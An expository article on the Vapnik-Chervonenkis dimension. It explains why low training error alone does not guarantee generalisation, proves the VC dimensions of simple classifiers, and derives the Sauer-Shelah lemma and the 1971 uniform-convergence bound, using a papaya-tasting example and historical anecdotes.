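# The VC dimension: what it measures, what it guarantees, and whether it can tell you that a classifier will generalise

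## Why low training error does not by itself show that a classifier will work on new data

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest collection of points that the set can label in every possible way. It belongs to statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from examples will also hold for new ones. Two Soviet researchers, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, began working together on pattern recognition in Moscow in 1962. They soon asked why a rule that makes no errors on its training examples should be expected to make few on new ones, and *Measures of Complexity* (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015) places this question at the origin of the theory. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of the main results in 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971.

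### The setting

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell tasty papayas from bad ones before buying. The newcomer notes the colour and softness of each fruit, tastes it, and writes down yes or no for whether it is tasty. After m fruits, the newcomer has m training examples, each a description with a label. A classifier is any function that takes a description and returns yes or no.

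The theory assumes that all examples, training and new alike, are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Statisticians call such examples i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". The distribution can be anything, and the learner knows nothing about it beyond the sample. But a guarantee that rests on this assumption no longer applies if the new examples come from a different distribution, as they might when a classifier trained on papayas from one island is used on papayas from another.

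The true error of a classifier is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, when that example comes from the same source as the training examples. Nobody can compute the true error, because the source is unknown. The training error is the share of the m training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and it can be computed. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, and most of the theory consists of attempts to bound it. The test error is the share of errors on examples kept out of training, and it estimates the true error.

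An obvious way to learn is to pick a classifier with the lowest training error, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The learner picks from a hypothesis class, the set of all classifiers that the method could output, and must choose this class before seeing the data. For papayas, it might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two". The single function that training produces is the fitted classifier.

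Even a randomly drawn sample can mislead. Suppose 70% of the island's papayas are tasty and the newcomer happens to taste only bad ones. ERM may then return the rule "no papaya is tasty", which has zero training error and a true error of 70%. With ten fruits, the chance of such a sample is 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million, and it shrinks quickly as m grows. No method can rule it out, so the guarantees below all allow for a small probability of failure, δ. The failure in the next example does not depend on bad luck, and more data does not fix it.

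### A lookup table with a perfect record

Suppose the descriptions of papayas are spread evenly over a square, and the tasty ones are exactly those in a smaller square inside it with half the area. A classifier stores the whole training set. If a new papaya's description matches a stored one exactly, the classifier returns the stored label. Otherwise it returns "not tasty".

A table that stores the label of every training papaya and returns "not tasty" for any other has zero training error on any sample, but its true error is 1/2. Each papaya is a point in a square, and a finite list of points has no area, so a new papaya almost never matches a stored one. The table therefore returns "not tasty" for practically every new fruit, and half of them are tasty. A table of a million papayas has the same true error as a table of ten, because a million points also have no area.

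Vapnik (2006), in *A Method of Minimizing Empirical Risk for the Problem of Pattern Recognition*, uses almost the same example to show that ERM alone guarantees nothing about performance on new data. ERM can output the lookup table because the table's training error is zero, and no classifier can have a lower one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a polynomial can represent the same function. For any training set, some polynomial is non-negative at the stored tasty papayas and negative everywhere else. A learner who runs ERM over polynomials of unlimited degree may therefore end up with the same classifier without setting out to build a table.

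The rule "tasty if inside the smaller square" also has zero training error on every sample, and its true error is zero. If a hypothesis class contains both this rule and the table, training error cannot distinguish them. Trust in a fitted classifier therefore needs another justification, and the natural place to look is the hypothesis class from which the learner picked it.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

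Training error can be trusted when the rule is chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose the newcomer writes down one rule before tasting anything, say "orange and slightly soft means tasty", and then tastes m papayas to check it. The rule's true error is the probability that it is wrong about a papaya. The check amounts to m independent tosses of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with that probability, and the share of wrong answers estimates it.

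The law of large numbers implies that this estimate converges to the truth, though it gives no rate. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, does. For a classifier chosen without reference to the m examples,

P( |true error − error on the m examples| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2·exp(−5), or about 1.3%. So a rule that errs on 12% of 1,000 papayas very probably has a true error between 7% and 17%. Because ε is squared in the bound, halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* says a one-point margin at 95% confidence takes roughly 15,000 examples. That figure covers deviations in one direction only, and covering both takes about 18,400.

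The inequality holds for any rule fixed before the examples are collected, whatever the rule's source or complexity, which is why a test set works. A neural network with a billion weights gets the same guarantee as a one-line rule.

Learning means comparing many rules on the data and keeping the best, but the fixed-rule case covers only one rule. In lecture slides for a course at Caltech, the computer scientist Yaser Abu-Mostafa calls this case "verification". Testing that rule on data shows how good it is, and it may turn out to be terrible.

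### What goes wrong when the data choose the classifier

In a coin analogy from the same lecture, Abu-Mostafa uses each coin to represent a classifier and ten heads to represent a perfect record on the training set. If a fair coin is tossed ten times, the chance of ten heads is about 0.1%. If 1,000 fair coins are tossed ten times each, the chance that at least one comes up heads every time is more than 60%. The 0.1% figure is still correct for any single coin chosen in advance, but it doesn't justify concluding that a coin picked out because it came up heads ten times favours heads.

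If a rule is fixed before the m examples are drawn, each of its m answers has an independent chance of being wrong, equal to the rule's true error. This does not hold for a fitted classifier, because the classifier itself depends on all m examples. The lookup table is the extreme case, because it is certain to be right on every training example but has a one-half chance of being right on a new papaya.

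Even experienced people have assumed that low training error shows a rule will work on new data. In the summer of 1965, Vapnik and Chervonenkis reviewed a paper by the mathematician Yakov Khurgin and a student named Loginov, who had calculated that about 300 observations bring ERM within 10% of the best achievable error, with no restriction on the rules. Khurgin argued that because a good estimate exists for any given rule, it exists for all of them, including the one that training selects. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015) gives the reply. The chance that a random person met in Moscow has syphilis may be one in 100,000, but it is much higher for someone met in a venereal clinic, even though the clinic is also in Moscow. Similarly, a search for the rule with the fewest training errors favours rules whose training error is, by chance, lower than their true error. Khurgin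 objected that Vapnik and Chervonenkis were demanding uniform convergence, and Chervonenkis agreed.

### Paying for the choice: finite classes

Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for every classifier in the class at once. If that holds, the two are close for whichever classifier the learner chooses, regardless of how it chooses.

For a finite class, one elementary fact is enough to prove it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities; this is the union bound. Let H be the hypothesis class and |H| the number of classifiers in it. For each classifier, the bad event is a sample on which its training error misses its true error by more than ε, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that event to 2·exp(−2mε²). Adding up over the class gives

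P( some classifier in H has a gap larger than ε ) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2mε²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

|true error − training error| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

With 10,000 examples, a class of one million classifiers and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.8, ln(2/δ) is 3.7, and the bound on the gap between training error and true error is 0.030, or 3 percentage points. A fitted classifier with a training error of 4% therefore has a true error of at most 7%, with 95% confidence. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the bound would be 1.4 points, so choosing from a million classifiers adds about 1.6 points. Choosing from a trillion would raise the bound to 4.0 points. The bound increases so little because it depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm.

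The count has to include every classifier the method could have returned on a different sample. Someone who tries one class of classifiers and switches to a second after a poor result has in effect searched both.

The bound also justifies ERM. If ε is the margin, the fitted classifier's true error is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of the classifier with the lowest true error in the class, whose training error is at most its own true error plus ε. The fitted classifier's true error is therefore within 2ε of the lowest in the class, or within six percentage points in the example. That lowest error may still be high, because a small class may not contain a useful classifier.

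Far fewer examples are enough if some classifier in the class makes no errors, which is called the realisable setting. A classifier with true error above ε gets all m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). Summing over the class as before, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every classifier with no training errors has true error at most ε. For a million classifiers, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,700 examples. The general formula gives about 87,500 for a gap of one percentage point between training error and true error.

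Vapnik and Chervonenkis obtained this realisable version in 1963, and it was their first statistical result. In *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, Gammerman and Vovk (2015) call it a real breakthrough that the formula included the number of rules at all, although that may seem strange today. Most colleagues at the time saw no reason to include it.

### Where counting stops working

Suppose the newcomer now separates tasty from bad papayas with a straight line across the chart of colour and softness. This is about the simplest kind of classifier in practical use, but there are infinitely many lines, so |H| and the bound are both infinite for any number of examples. The union bound therefore gives no information about whether lines generalise well. In the 1965 argument, Loginov asked whether the two critics really doubted that ERM works for linear rules. Chervonenkis recalls them answering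 that they believed it did, but could not prove it without assuming that the space of inputs was discrete.

One way around this is to count only the rules a computer can represent. If it stores each number in 64 bits, a rule with three adjustable numbers, enough for a line in the plane, can take at most 2^192 different forms. The class is then finite, with ln|H| about 133, and with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is 8.3 points. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend this method for rough estimates, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But the margin depends on how the computer stores the numbers. With 32 bits per number it drops to 5.9 points, even though the data are the same and the lines are the same up to rounding.

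Finiteness also does not separate the classes that can be learned from those that cannot. Two 64-bit features allow 2^128 possible descriptions of a papaya, so the class of all yes/no functions on them, including lookup tables, is finite too. Its ln|H| is about 2 × 10^38, and the bound is useless until the sample contains more than that many examples.

The sum in the union bound is also too large. It would be accurate if the bad events never happened together, but similar classifiers fail together. Bloch (2020), in *Introduction to VC dimension*, draws two different lines that split a set of training points in the same way and so have the same training error. The union bound includes a separate term for each of them, and for each of the infinitely many lines between them that also agree on every training point.

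This suggests that something smaller could replace the count, but not for every class. Without rounding, the lookup tables also form an infinite class, and uniform convergence fails for them because on every sample some table has zero training error and a true error of one half. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) open *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* by warning that such convergence can fail even in the simplest examples, then seek criteria for when it holds. Vapnik's later account keeps the form of the finite bound, a probability for one fixed classifier times a factor for the class, but replaces the number of classifiers in the class with some measure of the class's "capacity". That measure has to be small for straight lines and unlimited for lookup tables, though both classes are infinite.

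## Shattering, and the VC dimension of simple classifiers

Ten papayas have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of yes/no labels. Suppose the newcomer judges them only by softness, with rules of the form "tasty if the softness is below a". There is one such rule for every number a, so the class is infinite. But if the ten fruits all differ in softness, these rules produce only 11 of the 1,024 labellings, because the labels change only when a passes the softness of one of the fruits. Lookup tables produce all 1,024. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore count the labellings that a class can produce on a sample, because this number can be small even when the class is infinite.

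### Definitions

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if every possible yes/no labelling of the points is produced by some classifier in the class. A set of m points has 2^m such labellings. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. If the class can shatter arbitrarily large sets, d is infinite.

A proof that a class has dimension d needs two parts:

1. The class shatters at least one set of d points.
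2. The class shatters no set of d + 1 points.

The second part also rules out all larger sets, because a class that shatters a set also shatters every subset of it (Sutherland, 2025, *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*).

Shattering can be described as a game between two players. Anna places some points, Boris gives each one a label, and Anna then searches the class for a classifier that gives exactly those labels. The class shatters the points if she can find one for every labelling Boris could choose. The order of the choices matters because Anna can place the points wherever she likes but can't move them once she has seen the labels. The VC dimension is the largest number of points she can place so that the class shatters them.

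Anna picks the positions, so the VC dimension isn't lowered by an arrangement that happens to fail. In the class of straight lines in the plane, each line gives one label to everything on one side and the other label to the rest. If three points lie in a row, Boris can label the middle one "no" and the outer two "yes", and no line produces that labelling. But Anna would place her three points in a triangle, where lines can produce all eight labellings.

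The reverse mistake is to find one set of points that the class fails to shatter and conclude that the dimension is smaller than the number of points. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns against this with the example of lines through a fixed origin. Their dimension is 2, but proving that it is less than 3 requires showing that they cannot shatter any set of three points, so a drawing of one such set is not enough.

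The constant n in the 1971 paper is one larger than d, because Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined n as the first sample size at which the class can no longer produce every labelling. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the modern definition and mentions "capacity" as an earlier name for the same number.

### Four small classes, with proofs

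One-sided thresholds, the softness rules above, have dimension 1. The class shatters a single fruit, because setting a above its softness gives "yes" and setting a below it gives "no". With two fruits, Boris labels the one with the lower softness "no" and the other "yes". Any rule that accepts the higher number also accepts the lower one, so Anna loses. If the class also contains the reversed rules, "tasty if the softness is above a", she can win with two fruits. She still loses with three, because no rule of either kind gives "yes, no, yes" in order of softness. The dimension of this larger class is 2, as MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* shows.

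Interval rules, of the form "tasty if the softness lies between a and b", also have dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither. With three points, an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so "yes, no, yes" is again impossible. Blumer and colleagues extend this to rules that accept points in any of up to s separate intervals, and show that these rules have dimension 2s. They can't shatter 2s + 1 points, because alternating labels that begin with "yes" would need s + 1 intervals.

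Straight lines in the plane have dimension 3. Anna places three points in a triangle. If Boris gives all three the same label, a line that misses the triangle works. Otherwise one point has a different label from the other two, and a line can cut off that corner.

To show that lines shatter no set of four points, a standard proof uses Radon's theorem. In the plane, the theorem says that any four points split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. The convex hull of a group is the smallest convex shape that contains it, or equivalently the set of all weighted averages of its points. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves the theorem with simple algebra. Call the points x₁ to x₄ and look for four numbers α₁ to α₄, not all zero, that satisfy

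α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃ + α₄x₄ = 0 and α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ = 0

Each point has two coordinates, so the first condition amounts to two equations and the second adds one more. Three such equations in four unknowns always have a solution other than all zeros. Since the α's add up to zero, some are positive and some are negative. Put the points with positive α in group P and the others in group N, and let s be the sum of the positive α's. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by s gives

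Σ over P of (αᵢ/s)·xᵢ = Σ over N of (−αᵢ/s)·xᵢ

The weights on each side are at least zero and add up to 1, so each side is a weighted average. The two sides are equal, so they give the same point, which lies in both hulls. For the corners of a square, taken in order, the α's are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the shared point is the centre, where the diagonals cross.

Boris now labels P "yes" and N "no". A line classifier computes a score w₁·colour + w₂·softness + b and answers "yes" if the score is at least zero. If some line gave these labels, every point in P would have a score of at least zero, and so would any weighted average of those points. Every point in N would have a negative score, and so would any weighted average of those. The shared point is a weighted average of each set, so its score would have to be both at least zero and negative. This is impossible, so no line gives these labels.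 The argument also covers points exactly on the line, because a score of zero counts as "yes". Sutherland found that *Understanding Machine Learning* omits this case in its proof for boundaries through the origin, and repaired the proof.

Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have dimension 4. Anna places four points in a diamond, at the far left, far right, top and bottom. For any group that Boris labels "yes", she draws the smallest rectangle around it. Each remaining point lies further out in its own direction than the whole group, so it stays outside. If Boris labels every point "no", she draws a rectangle that contains none of them. Wherever Anna places five points, Boris can pick out a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point, which leaves at least one other. He labels one leftover point "no" and the rest "yes". Any rectangle that contains all the "yes" points also contains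 the leftover point, so Anna loses.

If colour and softness vary continuously and independently, four random papayas form a diamond only a sixth of the time. In the other cases, at least one fruit lies inside the smallest rectangle around the other three, so rectangles cannot shatter the set, but their VC dimension is still 4.

The second half of these proofs is usually harder because it has to cover every arrangement. One example comes from geometry. A simple polygon can be pictured as a floor plan without holes, where each position on the floor classifies a fixed set of objects as visible or hidden. In 1998 Pavel Valtr constructed a floor plan with six objects where, for each of the 64 subsets, exactly those objects are visible from some position. *The VC-Dimension of Visibility in Simple Polygons Is Six* (2026) proves that no floor plan allows this with seven objects. The proof divides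 the arrangements into 74 cases and uses a computer-checked refutation for each.

### Half-spaces and finite classes

In k dimensions, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, takes the place of a line classifier. Half-spaces have VC dimension k + 1, so a linear rule that uses 1,000 measurements has VC dimension 1,001. Radon's theorem holds for any k + 2 points in k dimensions, with the same proof, so no set of k + 2 points can be shattered. To show that some set of k + 1 points can be, Anna chooses the origin and the k points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Boris labels each point +1 or −1, with y₀ the label of the origin and yᵢ the label of the i-th other point. Anna sets the weight of coordinate i to yᵢ and the constant b to y₀/2. The score is then y₀/2 at the origin and yᵢ + y₀/2 at the i-th point, so every point gets the right sign.

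Balls, the rules that accept everything within some distance of a centre, have the same dimension as half-spaces. Richard Dudley derived the upper limit for balls from the one for half-spaces, and *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) extends his technique to spheres and hyperbolic spaces. In the plane, his argument is that if discs could shatter four points, then for any split of the points into two groups, one disc would contain only the first group and another only the second. A line through the two places where the circles cross, or between the discs if they don't meet, would then separate the groups. Lines would therefore also shatter the four points, which is impossible.

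For a finite class, d is at most log₂|H|, because shattering d points requires a different classifier for each of their 2^d labellings. A class of one million classifiers therefore has dimension at most 19, and a class with a single classifier has dimension 0. The dimension can be far below this limit, as it is for a class of one million different one-sided thresholds, which has dimension 1.

The VC dimension also removes the dependence on computer precision that made counting unsatisfactory. The lines that a computer can store are a subset of all lines, so their dimension is at most 3, however many bits each number uses. Blumer and colleagues compare the count with the dimension for linear rules on n yes/no features. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) different rules. For 100 features, the base-2 logarithm of the count is therefore at least 4,950, while the half-space result limits the dimension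 to 101.

### Why the dimension is not a count of parameters

Thresholds, intervals, lines and axis-aligned rectangles have 1, 2, 3 and 4 parameters, and their VC dimensions are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. This match is a useful rule of thumb. *VC-dimension for Characterizing Classifiers* (Williams, 2007), a set of slides adapted from a tutorial by the computer scientist Andrew Moore, gives Moore's "private opinion" that the number of parameters is often what counts. Lecture notes from UC Irvine also call the match approximately right in many cases, but give rectangles at any angle as an exception. These have one more parameter than axis-aligned rectangles, for the angle, but their VC dimension is 7 instead of 4.

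Even for lines, whether the VC dimension equals the number of parameters depends on how the classifier is described. Doubling w₁, w₂ and b leaves every label unchanged, so two numbers, an angle and a distance from the origin, are enough to describe the same classifier. The VC dimension is 3 under both descriptions because it depends only on which functions are in the class.

| Class | Adjustable numbers | VC dimension |
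|---|---|---|
| One-sided thresholds | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Lines in the plane | 3 weights, or an angle and a distance | 3 |
| Axis-aligned rectangles | 4 | 4 |
| Rectangles at any angle | 5 | 7 |
| Convex polygons with at most k corners | 2k | 2k + 1 |
| Thresholds written as a sum of seven numbers | 7 | 1 |
| Sine classifiers | 1 | infinite |

It is easy to add parameters without raising the dimension. Williams asks for a classifier with seven parameters and dimension 1, and one answer is "tasty if the softness is below a₁ + a₂ + … + a₇". Only the sum matters, so these are the one-sided thresholds again, and the dimension would still be 1 with a million parameters.

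A more general result, set as an exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning*, covers classifiers that answer "yes" when a score is positive. Suppose the possible scores form a vector space, meaning that adding two of them or multiplying one by a number gives another possible score. Then the VC dimension equals the dimension of that space, which is the smallest number of scores from which all the others can be built this way. If the newcomer records softness in two units and gives each its own weight, the linear rule has four adjustable numbers, but its VC dimension is still 3.

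The result also gives the dimension of polynomial rules. A polynomial of degree at most 2 in colour and softness is a weighted sum of six terms (1, x, y, x², xy and y²), so the dimension is 6. With no limit on the degree, the dimension is infinite, which is consistent with the earlier finding that polynomials can imitate a lookup table. Finding the dimension of neural networks takes other methods, because the sum of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network of the same size.

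### One parameter and infinite dimension

The opposite case is a class with a single parameter and infinite VC dimension. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, credits it to Esther Levin and John Denker. Each classifier in the class labels a number x "yes" if sin(αx) is positive and "no" otherwise, where the parameter α sets how fast the wave oscillates.

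Anna places her points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, with the i-th point at 10^(−i). After Boris labels them, she starts with 1, adds 10^i for every point i labelled "no", and multiplies the total by π to get α.

Suppose there are three points and the labels are "no, yes, no". Then α = (1 + 10 + 1000)π = 1011π. The sine repeats every 2π, so Anna can subtract any even multiple of π:

- At x = 0.1, αx is 101.1π, which is equivalent to 1.1π. The sine is negative, so the answer is "no".
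- At x = 0.01, αx is 10.11π, which is equivalent to 0.11π. The sine is positive, so the answer is "yes".
- At x = 0.001, αx is 1.011π. The sine is negative, so the answer is "no".

The same calculation works for any number of points, and LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* goes through it for a rescaled version of the points. At point j, each "no" label at a later point i contributes 10^(i−j) times π, which is an even multiple of π and so has no effect. If point j has the label "no", it contributes π, which flips the sign of the sine. The starting 1 and the "no" labels at earlier points add a positive remainder of at most one ninth of π, which is too small to change the sign. The sine is therefore positive at every point labelled "yes" and negative at every point labelled "no". Anna can win with any number of points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

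This works because one real number can have any number of digits. Leaving out the rightmost digit, 1011 read from right to left is a list of Boris's labels, with 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". The parameter is a lookup table written as a single number. On a computer that stores α in 64 bits, the class has at most 2^64 classifiers, so its dimension is at most 64, which is still far more than the number of parameters, one.

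Burges also shows that this class cannot shatter the four points 1, 2, 3 and 4, because it cannot give them the labels "yes, yes, no, yes". Let δ be the remainder when α is divided by 2π. The first two labels require δ to lie between 0 and π/2, and the third requires it to be at least π/3. Then 4δ lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the fourth answer is "no". Straight lines similarly cannot shatter three points in a row. Infinite VC dimension means that the class shatters some set of every size, but it can still fail to shatter particular small sets.

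### Polygons and nearest neighbours

Convex polygons with at most k corners have dimension 2k + 1. If the number of corners is unlimited, the dimension is infinite, because Anna can place any number of points on a circle and, after Boris has labelled them, draw the polygon whose corners are the "yes" points. Every "no" point is on the circle between two corners and so lies outside the polygon. If there are only one or two "yes" points, she draws a thin triangle around them, and if there are none, she draws a polygon elsewhere.

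One-nearest-neighbour classification gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. Its class contains every function it could produce from any training set. For any set of distinct points and any labels, we can use those labelled points as the training set. Each point is then its own nearest neighbour and gets its own label back, so the VC dimension is infinite. The same argument applies to lookup tables. Burges notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers still often predict well.

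### What the number ignores

The definition does not involve probability, so the VC dimension does not depend on the distribution of the examples. Suppose that on one island softness rises in exact proportion to colour, so that all papayas lie on one straight line in the chart. Line classifiers can then shatter at most two of the island's papayas. But if every point in the plane is a possible input, the VC dimension of the class is still 3, even though no three papayas on the island form a triangle.

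The VC dimension also does not depend on the training method. It is the same whether a learner searches the class for the lowest training error, picks a classifier from it at random, or almost always returns a simple rule but could return any rule in the class. Burges distinguishes the dimension, which is a property of the class of functions, from training error and true error, which are properties of the one function that training picked.

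The actual labels don't matter either. Shattering concerns every labelling Boris could choose, including ones that no real papayas would have. Line classifiers have dimension 3 whether the newcomer tastes each fruit carefully or labels it by tossing a coin.

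## How the VC dimension bounds the gap between training error and true error

The VC dimension depends only on the class, so a bound on the generalisation gap that uses only the VC dimension must hold for every source, training method and set of labels. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved such a bound by adapting the finite-class argument to add up a small probability of failure for each labelling rather than for each classifier.

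### The growth function

The growth function of a class, written Π(m), is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any m points:

Π(m) = max |{ (h(x₁), …, h(x_m)) : h in H }|

The maximum runs over all choices of the points x₁ to x_m. A class shatters some set of m points exactly when Π(m) = 2^m, so d is the largest m for which this equality holds.

For the one-sided softness thresholds, Π(m) = m + 1. For intervals, it is 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2, because an interval picks out either no fruit or a run of neighbouring ones. Ten fruits can therefore be labelled in 56 ways. For lookup tables, Π(m) = 2^m.

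By definition, a class of VC dimension d misses at least one labelling of every set of d + 1 points. The definition doesn't directly limit how many labellings the class can produce on larger sets, but a limit follows from it. A class of dimension 3 can produce 15 of the 16 labellings of some four points, but it can't produce most of the 1,024 labellings of any ten points.

### The Sauer-Shelah lemma

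If a class has VC dimension d, then

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For d = 3 and ten points, the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176.

| Points | All labellings | Limit for a class with d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 166,751 |

The proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* works by setting one point aside. Let B(m, d) be the largest possible number of labellings of m points in a collection that shatters no d + 1 of them. Take a collection of that size and cover up the last point. Some labellings of the first m − 1 points occur in the collection with only one label for the last point, and some occur with both. If a of them occur with one label and b with both, the collection has a + 2b members. Split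 this total into (a + b) + b and bound each part:

- The a + b labellings of the first m − 1 points cannot shatter d + 1 points, because the whole collection does not. So a + b is at most B(m − 1, d).
- The b labellings that occur with both labels cannot shatter even d points. If they did, the last point could join those d points with either label, and the collection would shatter d + 1. So b is at most B(m − 1, d − 1).

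Therefore B(m, d) ≤ B(m − 1, d) + B(m − 1, d − 1). Binomial coefficients satisfy a matching identity, Pascal's rule: C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1). The starting values are B(m, 0) = 1, because two different labellings would disagree at some point and so shatter it, and B(0, d) = 1, because with no points there is only the empty labelling. The lemma follows by induction.

Interval rules on three papayas illustrate this step. They produce seven labellings, all except "yes, no, yes". If the first two fruits are labelled "no, no", "no, yes" or "yes, yes", the third can take either label, but after "yes, no" it can only be "no". So a = 1 and b = 3, and the total is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The proof requires that the labellings that continue both ways do not shatter the first two fruits, and these three don't, because "yes, no" is not among them.

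Some classes reach the limit exactly. A lookup table with room for only three entries, which labels the papayas listed in it "tasty" and all others "not tasty", has VC dimension 3. Given ten papayas, it can label any group of at most three "tasty", which gives 176 labellings. Lines in the plane also have VC dimension 3 but produce at most 92 labellings of ten points.

A simpler but looser limit is easier to use in formulas. For m ≥ d,

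Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^d

where e is about 2.718. With d = 3 and m = 100 this gives about 744,000 instead of 166,751. Either way, once m passes d the growth function is at most a polynomial of degree d, while 2^m keeps doubling. Nothing in between is possible. If d is finite the growth function is at most polynomial, and if d is infinite it equals 2^m for every m, so no class has a growth function like 2^√m.

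According to Bottou (2013), *In hindsight*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis stated a version of the lemma in 1968 without proof, most likely because the journal allowed them three pages. Their 1971 proof gives a sum with one extra term, so for d = 3 and ten points it only shows that there are fewer than 386 labellings. Norbert Sauer proved the optimal limit in 1972. He told Bottou that Paul Erdős had brought the question to Calgary, but did not remember where Erdős had said it came from. Saharon Shelah published the result independently. In a story Sauer passed on, Shelah asked a colleague named Perles to prove the result a second time because both had forgotten that Perles had already done so.

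### Replacing the true error with a second sample

Counting the labellings of the training sample does not by itself bound the gap between training error and true error. Two lines that label all m training papayas the same way have the same training error, but their true errors can differ because they may disagree about papayas the newcomer has not tasted. The true error depends on the whole source, and an infinite class can still label papayas from that source in infinitely many ways.

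The proof removes the true error by imagining a second sample of m examples from the same source. Nobody has to collect it, and it is usually called a ghost sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis show that if m ≥ 2/ε², then

P( some classifier has a gap larger than ε ) ≤ 2·P( some classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2 )

Here and below, "gap" means the distance between training error and true error in either direction.

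To see why, suppose that ε = 0.1, m = 200, and some classifier has a training error of 4% and a true error of 16%. The ghost sample played no part in finding this classifier, so we can treat the classifier as fixed before the ghost sample was drawn. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average is far from its expected value, then gives at least an even chance that the classifier's error on the ghost sample is within 5 percentage points of 16%. If it is, the ghost-sample error is at least 11%, which is 7 points above the training error. So whenever some classifier's true error exceeds its training error by more than 10 points, there is at least an even chance that its errors on the two samples differ by 5 points or more. A gap above 10 points is therefore at most twice as likely as a difference of 5 points or more between the samples.

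Only 2m examples now matter. Once their true labels are fixed, two classifiers that label all of them the same way make the same errors on both samples, so only one of the two needs to be considered. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) observes that this leaves at most 2^(2m) functions, whatever the class. That number is finite even for lookup tables, but too large for the union bound to give a useful result. For a class with finite VC dimension d, the number is at most Π(2m), which the Sauer-Shelah lemma shows is far smaller than 2^(2m) once m is well above d.

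### Swapping examples at random

Drawing two samples of m examples has the same effect as drawing 2m examples together and splitting them at random into two halves. Suppose we have 20 papayas and deal ten into a training pile and ten into a ghost pile. Before dealing, we can list every labelling of the 20 fruits that the class can produce. This list depends on which fruits we have but not on how we deal them, so each labelling is fixed before the deal. The union bound requires this, which is why the proof introduces a second sample.

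Suppose one labelling from the list is wrong about six of the 20 fruits. It makes no errors on the training pile only if all six land in the ghost pile, which would put its error rates on the two piles 60 points apart. There are C(20, 6) = 38,760 equally likely sets of positions for the six fruits, and C(10, 6) = 210 of them lie entirely in the ghost pile, so the chance of this is about 0.5%.

For the general case, notice that the overall error rate in the basket is midway between the error rates of the two halves. If the halves differ by at least ε/2, then the training half is at least ε/4 away from the overall rate. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for examples drawn from a basket without putting them back, so the probability of this for one labelling is at most

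2·exp(−2m(ε/4)²) = 2·exp(−mε²/8)

Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote the exact probability as a sum of binomial coefficients and left out the "simple but long computation" that leads from it to this limit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, instead pairs each training example with one in the ghost sample and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. The difference between the error rates is then an average of m independent terms with random signs, and the standard tail bound for such averages gives the same exponent.

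### Adding up over the labellings

The basket has at most Π(2m) labellings to consider, so the union bound multiplies the limit for one labelling by Π(2m). The move from the true error to the ghost sample contributes another factor of 2. The result is the 1971 bound:

P( some classifier in H has a gap larger than ε ) ≤ 4·Π(2m)·exp(−mε²/8)

The exponential term bounds the chance that a random deal makes a single labelling misleading, and Π(2m) accounts for the choice among all the labellings. The 4 is the product of two factors of 2, one from the ghost sample and one from covering training errors that are too high as well as too low. If only a training error that is too low matters, 2 is enough, as in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. The condition m ≥ 2/ε² is unnecessary, because for smaller m the right-hand side is above 1 and the inequality is trivially true.

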